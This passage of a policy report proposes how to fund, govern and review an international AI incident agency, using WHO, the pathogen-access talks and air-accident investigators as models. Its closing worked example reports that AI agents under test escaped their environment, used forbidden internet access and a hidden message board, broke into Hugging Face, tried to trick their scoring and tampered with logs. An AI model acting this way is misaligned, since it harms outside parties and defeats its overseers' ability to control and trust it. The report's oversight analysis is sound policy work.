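Lack of money has hurt WHO's emergency work. WHO keeps a contingency fund to send people and supplies before donors respond to an appeal. In May 2026, as the Ebola epidemic was growing in DRC, the fund held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million, according to Sassmannshausen. The separate budget for emergency operations was $553 million short. WHO says it scaled back surveillance, laboratory support and field deployments in 2025. In 2024–25, it met six of its seven targets for helping countries prepare for emergencies, but only three of eight for detecting and responding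 to them. Lack of money was not the only reason for the missed targets, since responding to emergencies in war zones is harder than writing plans for them. But an oversight committee for WHO's emergencies programme warned that WHO could be repeating the mistake it made after the 2008 recession, when it also cut emergency teams.

WHO has also had trouble protecting its central functions. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* criticises WHO for making the largest budget cuts at headquarters, even though global health security is among the things only WHO can provide. Poorer members argued for protecting country offices instead, because they rely on them. An AI agency that combined an alarm system with aid to poor countries would face the same choice the first year its funding fell short, so the two should have separate budgets.

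#### Other departures

Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would follow the United States out of WHO. It had not reserved a right to leave when it joined, but WHO cannot keep a member against its will. In October 2026, Argentina, the United States and Israel opposed a UN declaration on pandemics that 153 states supported, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

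WHO has recovered from a worse loss of members. The Soviet Union and its allies announced their withdrawal in 1949 and 1950. WHO pointed out that its constitution did not allow withdrawal, listed them as inactive, and welcomed them back from the mid-1950s. Leaving the exit rules vague made it easier for them to return, but it did not make them pay while they were inactive.

An AI agency should assume that a large member will eventually leave. Its treaty could require a year's notice and oblige the departing country to keep reporting serious incidents during that year. Membership in the alarm system should also be separate from membership in the organisation. There is a precedent at WHO, since Liechtenstein and the Holy See are bound by the IHR although neither is a member. A future American government that disliked the agency's budget or public statements could then leave and stop paying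 but still receive the agency's warnings.

### Vaccines in return for pathogens

Scientists need samples of a new pathogen, or its genetic sequence, to make tests and vaccines. No international rule requires governments to share them, and Morich and colleagues note that the amended IHR did not change this. During COVID-19, scientists mostly shared them voluntarily. Poorer countries now want guarantees before they accept a duty to share.

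The Panel found that by the spring of 2021 rich countries had secured enough COVID-19 vaccine doses to cover their populations twice over, while fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received a single dose. COVAX, the scheme meant to supply everyone fairly, lacked money, and rich countries had already bought much of the early supply directly from manufacturers.

The dispute is older than COVID-19. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories in early 2007, after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. WHO's members agreed on a solution for influenza in 2011. Companies that use WHO's influenza laboratory network pay WHO a yearly contribution, and manufacturers sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in a pandemic. The scheme has raised more than $350 million, according to WHO. It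 does not cover other diseases, and no influenza pandemic has yet tested the contracts.

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 would extend the bargain to other pathogens. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators must still settle the details in an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and 60 countries must then ratify the Agreement before it takes effect. They began work on the annex in July 2025 and missed their first deadline, in May 2026. After another round of talks in November, they reaffirmed a new deadline, set for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

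#### What each side wants

*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African governments call access and benefits "two inseparable pillars on an equal footing". Under their "federated model", samples and data would stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer could use them only after signing an access agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Pakistan and India, speaking for their regions, also want access and benefits to have equal weight. Indonesia, speaking for another group, said that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

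Richer countries put speed first. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that many of them want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen and then share it on request. The EU worries that a government might find such a pathogen and keep quiet because nobody is ill yet. Other governments want to assess the risk before they report a pathogen, arguing that scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens no one.

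They also disagree about when benefits begin. According to Ramakrishnan, some rich countries want access to pathogens that could cause a PHEIC but would promise products only in a pandemic emergency. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, so this is one side's account of the other's position. If the account is accurate, developing countries have a fair objection, because WHO did not class the 2026 Ebola epidemic as a pandemic emergency and such a rule would not have entitled DRC to any products.

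Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks poorer countries are relying on weak leverage, because a company can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere and nobody can easily prove which sample led to which vaccine. Pakistan responds to the first point that finding a sequence elsewhere is different from getting it quickly, legally and with a record of its origin. Love would impose the duty to share when a company seeks approval to sell a pandemic product. This would be easier to enforce, but the most valuable markets are in rich countries, so poorer countries would again depend on rich governments to act on their behalf.

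Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who co-chaired the talks on the Pandemic Agreement, warns in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that people who understand the negotiations leave when they go on too long. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalls in the same article that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts while African countries had one or two each. Forty-seven African countries coped by negotiating as a group. Most governments have even fewer AI specialists, so the organisers of any AI talks should pay for technical advisers whom small delegations can share.

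### What poorer countries could get from an AI agency

Countries without frontier developers have less to bargain with in AI than in health, because the logs of a dangerous model will usually be in California or Beijing, while a dangerous virus may appear first in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Poorer countries can still offer reports of harm to their people, sites for data centres, access to their markets and votes that give an agency legitimacy. In exchange, they could ask for three kinds of help.

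**Computing power** is scarce and expensive, so offering it would be an inducement. Cloud access is easier to supervise than a shipment of chips, and the agency could suspend it if a country broke the rules. That possibility would make recipients nervous, because someone abroad could interrupt their universities' research. Ho and colleagues also warn that poor internet service and a shortage of trained people can prevent countries from using what they receive.

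**Safety tools** include software patches, methods for testing models and specialists who can investigate an intrusion. They are the easiest benefit for rich countries to give, because securing a hospital's software in Nairobi also makes it harder for attackers to use the hospital's computers against a bank in London. Some tools, especially unpublished details of software flaws, could also help attackers. The agency could send the patch for a flaw first and explain the flaw later.

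**Access to models** is worth less than vaccine doses were in 2021, because people in most countries can already use capable models over the internet, and some developers publish their models' weights. The exception is a new model with strong defensive capabilities that a company has released only to selected customers. A country with a vulnerable power grid would have good reason to want early access, though the developer would reasonably fear misuse. Letting the country use the model under supervision on the developer's servers is a reasonable compromise.

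Ho and colleagues call it speculative that shared access would persuade countries to join a regime. The vaccine dispute suggests that the timing and legal form of the offer matter as much as its size. A general promise to share would be easiest to break during a crisis, when every government wanted the same engineers. The agency should sign contracts beforehand that reserve a fixed share of emergency staff and computing power for members that cannot pay. Following Love's advice, governments could make such a contract a condition of selling to public agencies. This condition would be much easier to check than whose data helped to train a model.

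A small guaranteed benefit should also go into the main treaty. If negotiators leave benefits to an annex, poorer countries will have to hold up the whole agreement to get them, as they are now doing over pathogens.

### What Washington and Beijing would ask for

Neither government has published terms for joining an AI agency with WHO's powers, so this report must infer their likely demands from their statements and actions elsewhere. The United States rejects global governance of AI outright. A later administration might accept a narrow alarm system, but it would probably insist that the agency have no authority over American companies, that military systems be exempt and that chip export controls stay off the agenda. After its complaints about WHO, the United States would also want China to match its contribution.

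China would probably ask for equal standing in the agency's leadership, senior posts for its nationals and a large programme for developing countries. It might also want the headquarters, since it has offered Shanghai as the home of its own proposed organisation. It would like relief from chip controls, the demand the United States is least likely to grant. China's resistance to WHO's second fee increase suggests it would also bargain hard over how much it pays.

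Both countries could accept equal fees, equal duties to report and an exemption for military systems. The exemption would leave a serious gap, since an escaped military system could do as much damage as a commercial one. The agency could reduce the gap by requiring a country to give warning whenever one of its military systems threatened civilian networks abroad, without having to explain what the system was for.

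### Who should pay for an AI agency

| Source of money | Advantage | Main danger | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government fees based on national income | Predictable and free of conditions | Members pay late or leave | WHO's assessed contributions |
| Government fees based on computing power | The countries that host the most risk pay the most | One or two countries pay nearly everything | The International Maritime Organization, which charges mainly by the size of a country's merchant fleet |
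| Compulsory levy on companies | The industry pays for its own oversight | Companies lobby to lower the rate | WHO's influenza scheme |
| Charges for inspections or certificates | Income rises with the workload | The agency comes to treat companies as customers | The European Medicines Agency, which gets most of its income from fees |
| Gifts from companies or their foundations | Quick to arrange | Donors choose the subjects and can stop giving | WHO's voluntary contributions |

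A new agency with no money will be tempted to accept gifts. After the American exit, the Novo Nordisk Foundation pledged WHO up to $58 million through 2028, according to Fierce Pharma's *After WHO loses its top donor in US*. The gift may well do good, but the foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, which sells obesity drugs, and WHO gives advice on such drugs. An AI agency should refuse money from frontier developers and from any foundation that holds a large stake in one. Free computing power and free use of models would also put the agency under an obligation to the donor, so it should pay for what it uses or have a legal right to it.

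Governments should pay the fees and decide whether to recover the cost by taxing companies. A company that disliked the agency's findings would then have to persuade a finance ministry to stop paying, which is harder than cancelling a grant.

No member should pay so much that its departure would cripple the agency. Suppose the budget is $200 million a year and the United States and China each pay 20%, or $40 million. If one left, a reserve equal to one year's budget could replace its fee for five years. Building that reserve would take time, and members tend to spend reserves when money is short, so the treaty should require a large majority to draw on it. The agency should also have a smaller, separate emergency fund that its head can spend within hours. Appealing to donors after an incident begins, as WHO does with outbreaks, would be too slow for an incident that lasted two days.

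### A club or a universal body

A small club could start sooner. It could include the United States, China and a few countries that make advanced chips or host important developers, and they would be more willing to exchange sensitive details there than in front of 190 delegations. They could also agree on stricter rules, because each would know what the others were giving up. The US-China incident channel is already a club of this kind, with two members.

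However, the club's members would decide what information other countries received. During COVID-19, countries with vaccines supplied their own populations first. Similarly, a club that learned of a software flaw early could patch its own networks without telling others, or even use the flaw for spying. Countries outside the club would have little reason to report incidents to it.

A universal body would hear from more victims and could warn everyone at once. But any large group of members could stall it, as the talks on the pathogen annex show, and losing the United States, its most important member, would hurt it more than it has hurt WHO. WHO has less money without the United States but can still detect outbreaks abroad, whereas an AI agency would lose its main source of information about many of the most capable models.

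A small group could write the technical criteria, handle confidential evidence and run joint exercises, while every country, whether or not it paid or belonged to the group, should be able to report an incident and receive warnings. The group's founding agreement would have to require it to pass on, within hours, any warning that other countries needed to protect themselves. The United States and China could add the same duty to their existing channel without creating an agency. This would give other countries some protection while they argued about fees, votes and headquarters.

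## Reviewing the agency and following up the findings

An AI agency with secure funding could still miss a warning or fail to act on one. Someone would then have to find out why, and someone would have to check that the agency and its members made the necessary changes. WHO has been reviewed many times, but there has been very little checking that changes followed. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions between the 2009 influenza pandemic and 2021. They published 16 reports on preparing for pandemics, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations.

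### Who answers for a late alarm

The IHR make it easy to avoid responsibility for a late alarm. A Director-General who waits can point to the Emergency Committee's advice, and the committee can reply that it only advises. Nobody has to examine a Director-General's decision not to convene the committee. Margaret Chan went more than four months without convening it in 2014, and she stayed in office until her term ended in 2017. The Ebola reviews led WHO to reorganise its emergency work, but they did not produce a procedure for judging future delays.

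WHO's structure makes responsibility even less clear. It has six regional offices, and the governments of each region in effect choose its director, who owes the job to them and not to the Director-General. In 2014 the African office led the early response to Ebola. An internal WHO draft, which the Associated Press obtained that October, said the regional director had filled senior country posts with political appointees and did not answer to Chan. Since 2016 emergency staff have had a single line of command, but governments still choose the regional directors. An AI agency could avoid this problem by giving regional offices no authority over alarms.

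WHO's Executive Board, which has 34 members and usually meets twice a year, is supposed to supervise the organisation between assemblies. It was in session in Geneva in the first week of February 2020. On 4 February Tedros told member states that China had 20,471 confirmed cases and 24 other countries had 176 between them. Most governments then wasted the rest of the month. The Independent Panel wrote that the Board's failure "to perform as an executive body" had been evident during the pandemic, and that earlier attempts to reform it had achieved little.

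Governments face no penalty for breaking the IHR, and they have resisted changing this. According to *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, 2024), negotiators removed explicit accountability measures that were in early drafts of the Pandemic Agreement. They also removed references to compulsory peer and external reviews from both the Agreement and the IHR amendments.

### Three recommendations over fifteen years

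Reviewers repeated some proposals after every emergency. The table tracks three of them across the reviews described in earlier sections. It also covers a 2016 committee led by Didier Houssin, which examined how the IHR had worked during Ebola.

| Proposal | 2011, after influenza | 2015–16, after Ebola | 2021, after COVID-19 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency money | Fineberg's committee asks for a fund of at least $100 million. | Stocking's panel supports a fund, and the World Health Assembly creates one in May 2015. | The Independent Panel asks for a facility that could release up to $100 billion. | WHO's fund held less than $20 million in May. The larger facility does not exist. |
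| A graded alarm | Fineberg's committee wants simpler pandemic phases and a measure of severity. | Stocking's panel suggests a level below the PHEIC. Houssin's committee proposes an "International Public Health Alert". | Wieler's committee proposes a "World Alert and Response Notice". | WHO's members have added a level above the PHEIC and none below it. |
| Protection for states that report | Fineberg's committee wants WHO to press governments to justify excessive travel and trade measures. | Stocking's panel suggests insurance against economic losses. The Harvard-LSHTM panel wants WHO to praise prompt reporters and list slow ones. | The Independent Panel says incentives must exist but recommends none. | No protection exists. |

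The emergency fund did best, although it was set up only after four years and an epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people. The members agreed on a target but did not require anyone to pay, so the fund has often been short of money. The World Bank has hosted a separate Pandemic Fund since 2022, but it pays for preparedness rather than response. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf found no progress by 2024 on money for the response, and appeals to governments for it continued in 2026.

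The lower level of alarm was nearly adopted. A draft of the IHR amendments in early 2024 included an "early action alert" for events short of a PHEIC, but negotiators dropped it. Protection for reporting states never came as close, probably because it would have required the most from governments. They would have had to pay compensation or give up some freedom to close their borders.

Each new panel had to argue for the same recommendations from the start, and no government ever had to explain why it had rejected the previous version. Repetition does not prove that a recommendation is right, but an AI agency should number every recommendation it receives and keep it on a public list until somebody carries it out or gives reasons for rejecting it.

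### The scorecards of 2024 and 2026

Clark and Johnson Sirleaf did compile such a list for their own proposals. They graded 28 separate recommendations from 2021, not counting an accountability heading that they graded red and that mostly repeated other recommendations.

| Grade in June 2024 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Green (good or substantial progress) | 2 |
| Yellow (some progress) | 6 |
| Between orange and yellow | 1 |
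| Orange (limited progress) | 9 |
| Red (none, or worsening) | 7 |
| Too little information to grade | 3 |

Clark and Johnson Sirleaf were not ideal judges of progress on their own proposals, and their grades were if anything too generous. They gave one green grade for WHO's publication of preparedness benchmarks, which required no government to do anything. They gave the other for WHO's authority to publish outbreak information without a government's approval, although the 2024 amendments barely changed that authority. The proposals they graded red included the leaders' council, rapid access to outbreak sites and the single seven-year term. They no longer insisted on the council and suggested an informal group of "champion" leaders instead.

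Clark and Johnson Sirleaf found that 99% of states parties submitted the annual self-assessment in 2023. Before the pandemic, many had skipped it or left it incomplete. However, they could not establish how many countries had updated their pandemic plans, because nobody tracked this systematically.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, published its last report in May 2026. The accompanying statement, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), concludes that a decade of investment has not kept pace with the risk. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines, even though an mpox vaccine already existed when the outbreak began. In allAfrica's *Why Africa* (2026), the virologist Oyewale Tomori agreed with the Board's conclusion but noted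 that many countries, particularly in Africa, had mostly not implemented its recommendations.

Governments had another chance to commit themselves that autumn, through a UN declaration on pandemics. They failed to reach consensus on it at a summit on 25 September, so the General Assembly adopted it by vote on 12 October, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*. The declaration acknowledges that spending on preparedness is about $15 billion a year too low. But its 64 clauses contain few measurable commitments or deadlines, according to allAfrica's *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026), a statement by a campaign group that the Independent Panel helps to convene.

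The group may have won one improvement, an earlier review of progress. A July draft gave the UN Secretary-General almost five years to report on progress, and the campaigners asked for three, according to Health Policy Watch's *Here is the 'Final Text' of UN Political Declaration on Pandemics*. Governments eventually decided to review progress in about two. But the declaration contains so few measurable promises that the reviewers will struggle to identify who has broken them.

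### Five kinds of reviewer

The Independent Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026) distinguishes monitoring (collecting and analysing information) from accountability (holding someone responsible for acting on it). Most of WHO's reviewers can monitor but cannot hold anyone accountable.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Access | Right to publish | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
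| One-off panels | Usually WHO's Director-General | WHO's files, and whatever governments choose to provide | Yes | None |
| Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee for WHO's emergencies programme, since 2016 | The Director-General | WHO's staff, documents and field operations | Yes, in regular reports to WHO's members | WHO's managers usually reply; governments need not |
| GPMB, 2018–2026 | The heads of WHO and the World Bank | Mostly published data and expert advice | Yes | None |
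| Executive Board's standing committee on emergencies, since 2022 | The Board, from its own members | Mainly what the Director-General tells it | Reports to the Board | The Board considers its advice |
| Air-accident investigators | National governments, but independently of the aviation regulator | Wreckage, flight recorders and other relevant records | Yes; a final report within a year if possible | A government must answer a recommendation within 90 days |

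One-off panels can attract prominent people and speak bluntly, because their members do not need to work with WHO afterwards. But once they disband, nobody is responsible for following up their findings. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf have kept their panel, The Independent Panel, going in their own time with grants from foundations, and it was still issuing statements in November 2026. However, one past funder was the Gates Foundation, which is also WHO's largest donor, and an official system should not rely on volunteers to find out whether anyone followed its advice.

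A standing committee can work faster than a newly formed panel. The oversight committee for WHO's emergencies programme published an interim review of the COVID-19 response in May 2020, a year before the Independent Panel's main report. The committee already knew the programme and did not have to recruit members or negotiate access. But the Director-General appoints its members, who then review the Director-General's emergency work. Its remit also covers only WHO, so it can contribute little when a government is at fault.

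The GPMB had the wider remit but lacked the standing to use it. In September 2019 it warned that countries were unprepared for a new respiratory virus other than influenza, according to The Independent Panel's *The next pandemic threat could emerge anywhere* (2025). Three months later, doctors in Wuhan were treating patients with such a virus. The GPMB worked inside WHO on too small a budget, and its secretariat reported to the Director-General's chief of staff. The board had no mandate to report to the World Health Assembly, the World Bank's governing bodies or the UN, so governments could ignore its findings without having to say so in a meeting.

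The GPMB, whose mandate ends this year, used its final report to call for a permanent, independent monitor. The Pandemic Agreement provides for a mechanism to help countries implement it, but the parties would set that up only at their second conference, six years after the Agreement takes effect. The standing committee on emergencies is not an obvious substitute, because its members represent governments, which an investigator might need to criticise. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf also thought the committee's place among WHO's other bodies was still unclear two years after its creation.

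### What air-accident investigators do differently

The Independent Panel opens its 2026 paper by crediting aviation's safety record partly to "investigating every incident and fixing every error". An annex to the international civil aviation treaty sets the rules for these investigations. The country where an aircraft crashes must investigate, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer may send representatives. The investigators must send other governments a preliminary report within 30 days. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, and the annex separates it from any proceedings to assign blame.

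The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel people to produce evidence. It lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff to an investigation but excludes their lawyers and insurers. Victims cannot use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide things from it. It cannot order a change, but the Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days with a plan or a reason for refusing. The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations. Many of these concern a single part or procedure, so broader proposals would be adopted less often, but the NTSB's rate is still much higher than the pandemic panels'.

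The aviation system has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, investigators cannot take a dangerous product out of use. Indonesian investigators issued a preliminary report a month after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, but regulators let the model keep flying, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. An AI agency must therefore be able to raise an alarm without an investigation. Second, a government can withhold an investigation's findings. China still had not published a final report three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in 2022, killing 132 people.

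Another difficulty is that some of the evidence may be in another country. A country where an aircraft crashes has the wreckage. But when an OpenAI model got into Australia's Medicare statistics service, Australia had its own server logs, while the record of why the model did it was in the United States. Australia could lead such an investigation only if American law required the company to cooperate.

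### A standing investigator for AI

An AI agency would need an investigator that could examine the agency itself as well as companies and governments. It should have these features from the start:

- **Independent members.** The agency's head should not appoint them. Member states could elect them for a single term from a list drawn up by national audit offices. Technical staff may have worked for a frontier developer, since most experts have, but should not handle cases involving a former employer.
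- **Automatic investigations.** One should begin after every declared emergency, every confirmed theft of model weights and every missed reporting deadline. The investigator should also examine a random sample of warnings that the agency dismissed.
- **Access to the agency's messages and to company evidence.** National law would have to provide the second, probably through a domestic investigator who must share findings by a deadline.
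- **A preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year.** The agency, companies and governments could correct errors and request narrow redactions but not block publication.
- **Replies within 90 days.** Anyone who receives a recommendation would have to accept it with a date or reject it with reasons. The investigator would publish the replies and name those who did not reply.

The random sample would help correct for hindsight. An investigator who knew that the agency had dismissed 400 similar reports and been right about 399 would judge the one mistake differently. Sampling would also give the investigator useful work in quiet years, when members would be tempted to cut the investigator's budget.

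Reviewers also need a standard set before the event. Health officials increasingly use "7-1-7", a target of seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven days to respond. The Independent Panel likes it because it tests how a whole system performs, while most other measures count plans. An AI agency could set targets, in hours, for the time between a company's first suspicion and its report, and between that report and a warning. The right numbers are unknown, so the investigator should revise the targets after the first few cases.

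Accident investigations deliberately avoid blame, because engineers and duty officers would stop explaining honest mistakes if they expected to be punished for them. An investigation by itself therefore does not hold anyone accountable for a late alarm. The investigator should establish what the agency's head knew and when, and a board of members should decide separately, within a fixed time, whether to take action. Concealing a report or ignoring a mandatory deadline would be grounds for dismissal, but making a reasonable judgement that turned out wrong would not.

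None of this would force the United States or China to answer a recommendation. The Independent Panel now favours incentives over obligations, and pressure from neighbouring countries over pressure from Geneva. That may suit African health ministries, but neither the United States nor China has a regional group of peers that can put much pressure on it. A public list of unanswered recommendations would be a weak tool against them, but it would at least give American and Chinese legislators and foreign buyers something specific to ask about.

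### The OpenAI dismissals

Investigators depend on company insiders who are willing to talk. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR published its findings in late August. By 2 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

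Kelvin Chan (2026) reports Korbak's and Balesni's accounts of their dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. The researchers' open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said the researchers feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

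OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations more specifically.

These accounts do not establish who is right. A researcher with permission to talk to an evaluator can still send something the permission does not cover, and a company can use a real but minor breach as a pretext. To decide between these explanations, someone would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

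The proposed investigator would have helped by giving staff a legal right to talk to it. METR was there by invitation, and because it is a private nonprofit, SB 53's protection for employees who go to the authorities may not cover conversations with it. American securities law has a stronger rule, which bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The countries that host frontier developers would need a similar rule for the AI investigator.

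The case also exposes gaps in the design. The dismissals came after METR had published its report, so protection that ended with the investigation would not have covered them. Protection should last at least two years, and a company that wants to dismiss a witness during that time should first have to send the investigator its reasons. Any dispute should go to an employment tribunal that can examine evidence in private, rather than to the investigator, which would have an interest in defending its own sources.

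Companies need protection too. At the start of an investigation, the company and the investigator should agree in writing which staff may speak to the investigator, through which secure channel, and what kinds of material are unrelated to the incident. Other staff could still approach the investigator in confidence. If Korbak and OpenAI had had such an agreement, they might still have disagreed, but about particular messages instead of each other's motives. The rules could not prevent retaliation that is much harder to prove than a dismissal, such as moving a researcher to a less interesting project.

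The agency's own staff would need the same right to go to the investigator. In May 2020 WHO withdrew a report on Italy's response to COVID-19 a day after publishing it, saying the report contained errors. Francesco Zambon, the WHO official who had coordinated the report, said a senior colleague had pressed him to misstate when Italy had last updated its pandemic plan. Zambon resigned the following year.

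## Worked example: the OpenAI agents incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have since published enough dates to apply the steps an AI agency would follow to the incident, from the first report to the alarm.

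### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report OpenAI published the same day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account. Notice to governments is the least documented step. OpenAI notified the EU, and a White House official told Reuters that the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

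| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | That team |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to agents in a hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find an administrator-level compromise of an internal system and open a security incident. | OpenAI's security team |
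| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in that system to its maker, JFrog. Tests resume the next day. | JFrog |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| By 16 July, exact dates unknown | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and reports it to law enforcement. | Hugging Face and law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. | The public |
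| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems goes off. Staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later. | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. | The victim |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. | The public |
| Unknown | The EU and the White House receive notice or a briefing. | Governments |
| By 29 July | OpenAI engages two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour. | Outside reviewers |
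| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside reviewers publish their reports. | The public |
| September, day unknown | The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes its account. | UN member states |

Hugging Face therefore announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, the company was unaware until Hugging Face published. Both versions are partly right. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July concerned its internal systems, and staff connected it to the break-in only the next day, when they compared stolen credentials with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up one of OpenAI's server names.

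Some officials in Wuhan knew more than they passed on, whereas at OpenAI the knowledge was split between different people. One team had seen forbidden internet access in May, and on-call staff knew about the message board in June. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. This explanation is convenient for the company, because poor communication sounds better than a decision to carry on. It also doesn't explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June, when they understood that the activity was real.

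### Would OpenAI have had to report it?

American law probably did not cover the incident. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and Mission Local reported that California officials repeated at a state hearing on 10 August that the incident fell below their threshold.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find the answer less clear. Only one California trigger could apply, the one for a model that deceives its developer. The agents may have used deception, and they attacked a real company, which the test was not designed to make them do. The most doubtful point is whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

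The evidence of deception grew stronger after the hearing. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that he and METR found the agents had spent days trying to trick the scoring system and had tried to tamper with logs. The report came out 16 days too late for the officials to consider. If a reporting rule depends on such facts, a company cannot know whether it had to report until it has finished investigating. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

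The legal deadlines would have made little difference here. Counting from 20 July, the EU code's five days for a cybersecurity breach ended on 25 July and California's 15 days would have ended on 4 August, but OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It matters more when the count should have started.

If companies had to send a brief report within 24 hours of losing control of a system, whether or not anyone was harmed, the clock would most plausibly have started on 5 July, when OpenAI opened a formal security incident. The report would have been due on 6 July, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote to JFrog that day, so the deadline was feasible. But its leaders would probably have reported an outage and a software flaw, because that is what they thought had happened, and an agency might have seen no reason to reply.

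The law could instead start the reporting deadline as soon as any employee responsible for monitoring sees a listed event, regardless of what management understands. That rule would have produced a report in late May, but it would also produce many reports about agents that only opened a forbidden web page.

### Who could have checked the facts

Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. An agency with WHO's right to ask about a rumour could have sent traces from that log to every frontier developer on 16 July and asked each one whether its systems had contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a day to make the connection after its own alert, so it might have replied by 18 July. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but the agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own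 systems on 19 July.

OpenAI might also have replied in good faith that it knew of nothing. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An agency would need to send specific evidence, such as a server name, because a company could too easily answer a general question with a quick no.

The outside review was real but narrow. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They concentrated on 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board.

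That scope suited a study of the agents' behaviour, but it largely left out May and June, when people at OpenAI saw warning signs and had to decide how to respond. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist the company's lawyers. Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did far more thoroughly than what the company knew. An investigator with a legal right to read staff messages could have started with the decision of 27 June.

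### Would the alarm have gone off?

The IHR's four questions need only small changes to fit an AI incident. As in the IHR, a government that answered yes to any two would have to notify the agency.

| Adapted question | On 5 July | On 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Arguable. The known damage was inside OpenAI. | Arguable. Agents had taken credentials and some private data from another company. |
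| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes. OpenAI called it "unprecedented" the next day. |
| Could it affect other countries? | Yes, if responders had known about the internet access seen in May | Yes. The agents had also used accounts on other online services. |
| Might other countries restrict the product? | Unlikely | Possible |
| Result | Depends on who is answering | Notify |

On 5 July, OpenAI as a company had the facts needed to answer yes to two questions, but the people handling the incident apparently did not have them. By 20 July, the answer was clear even to someone who thought the damage was minor.

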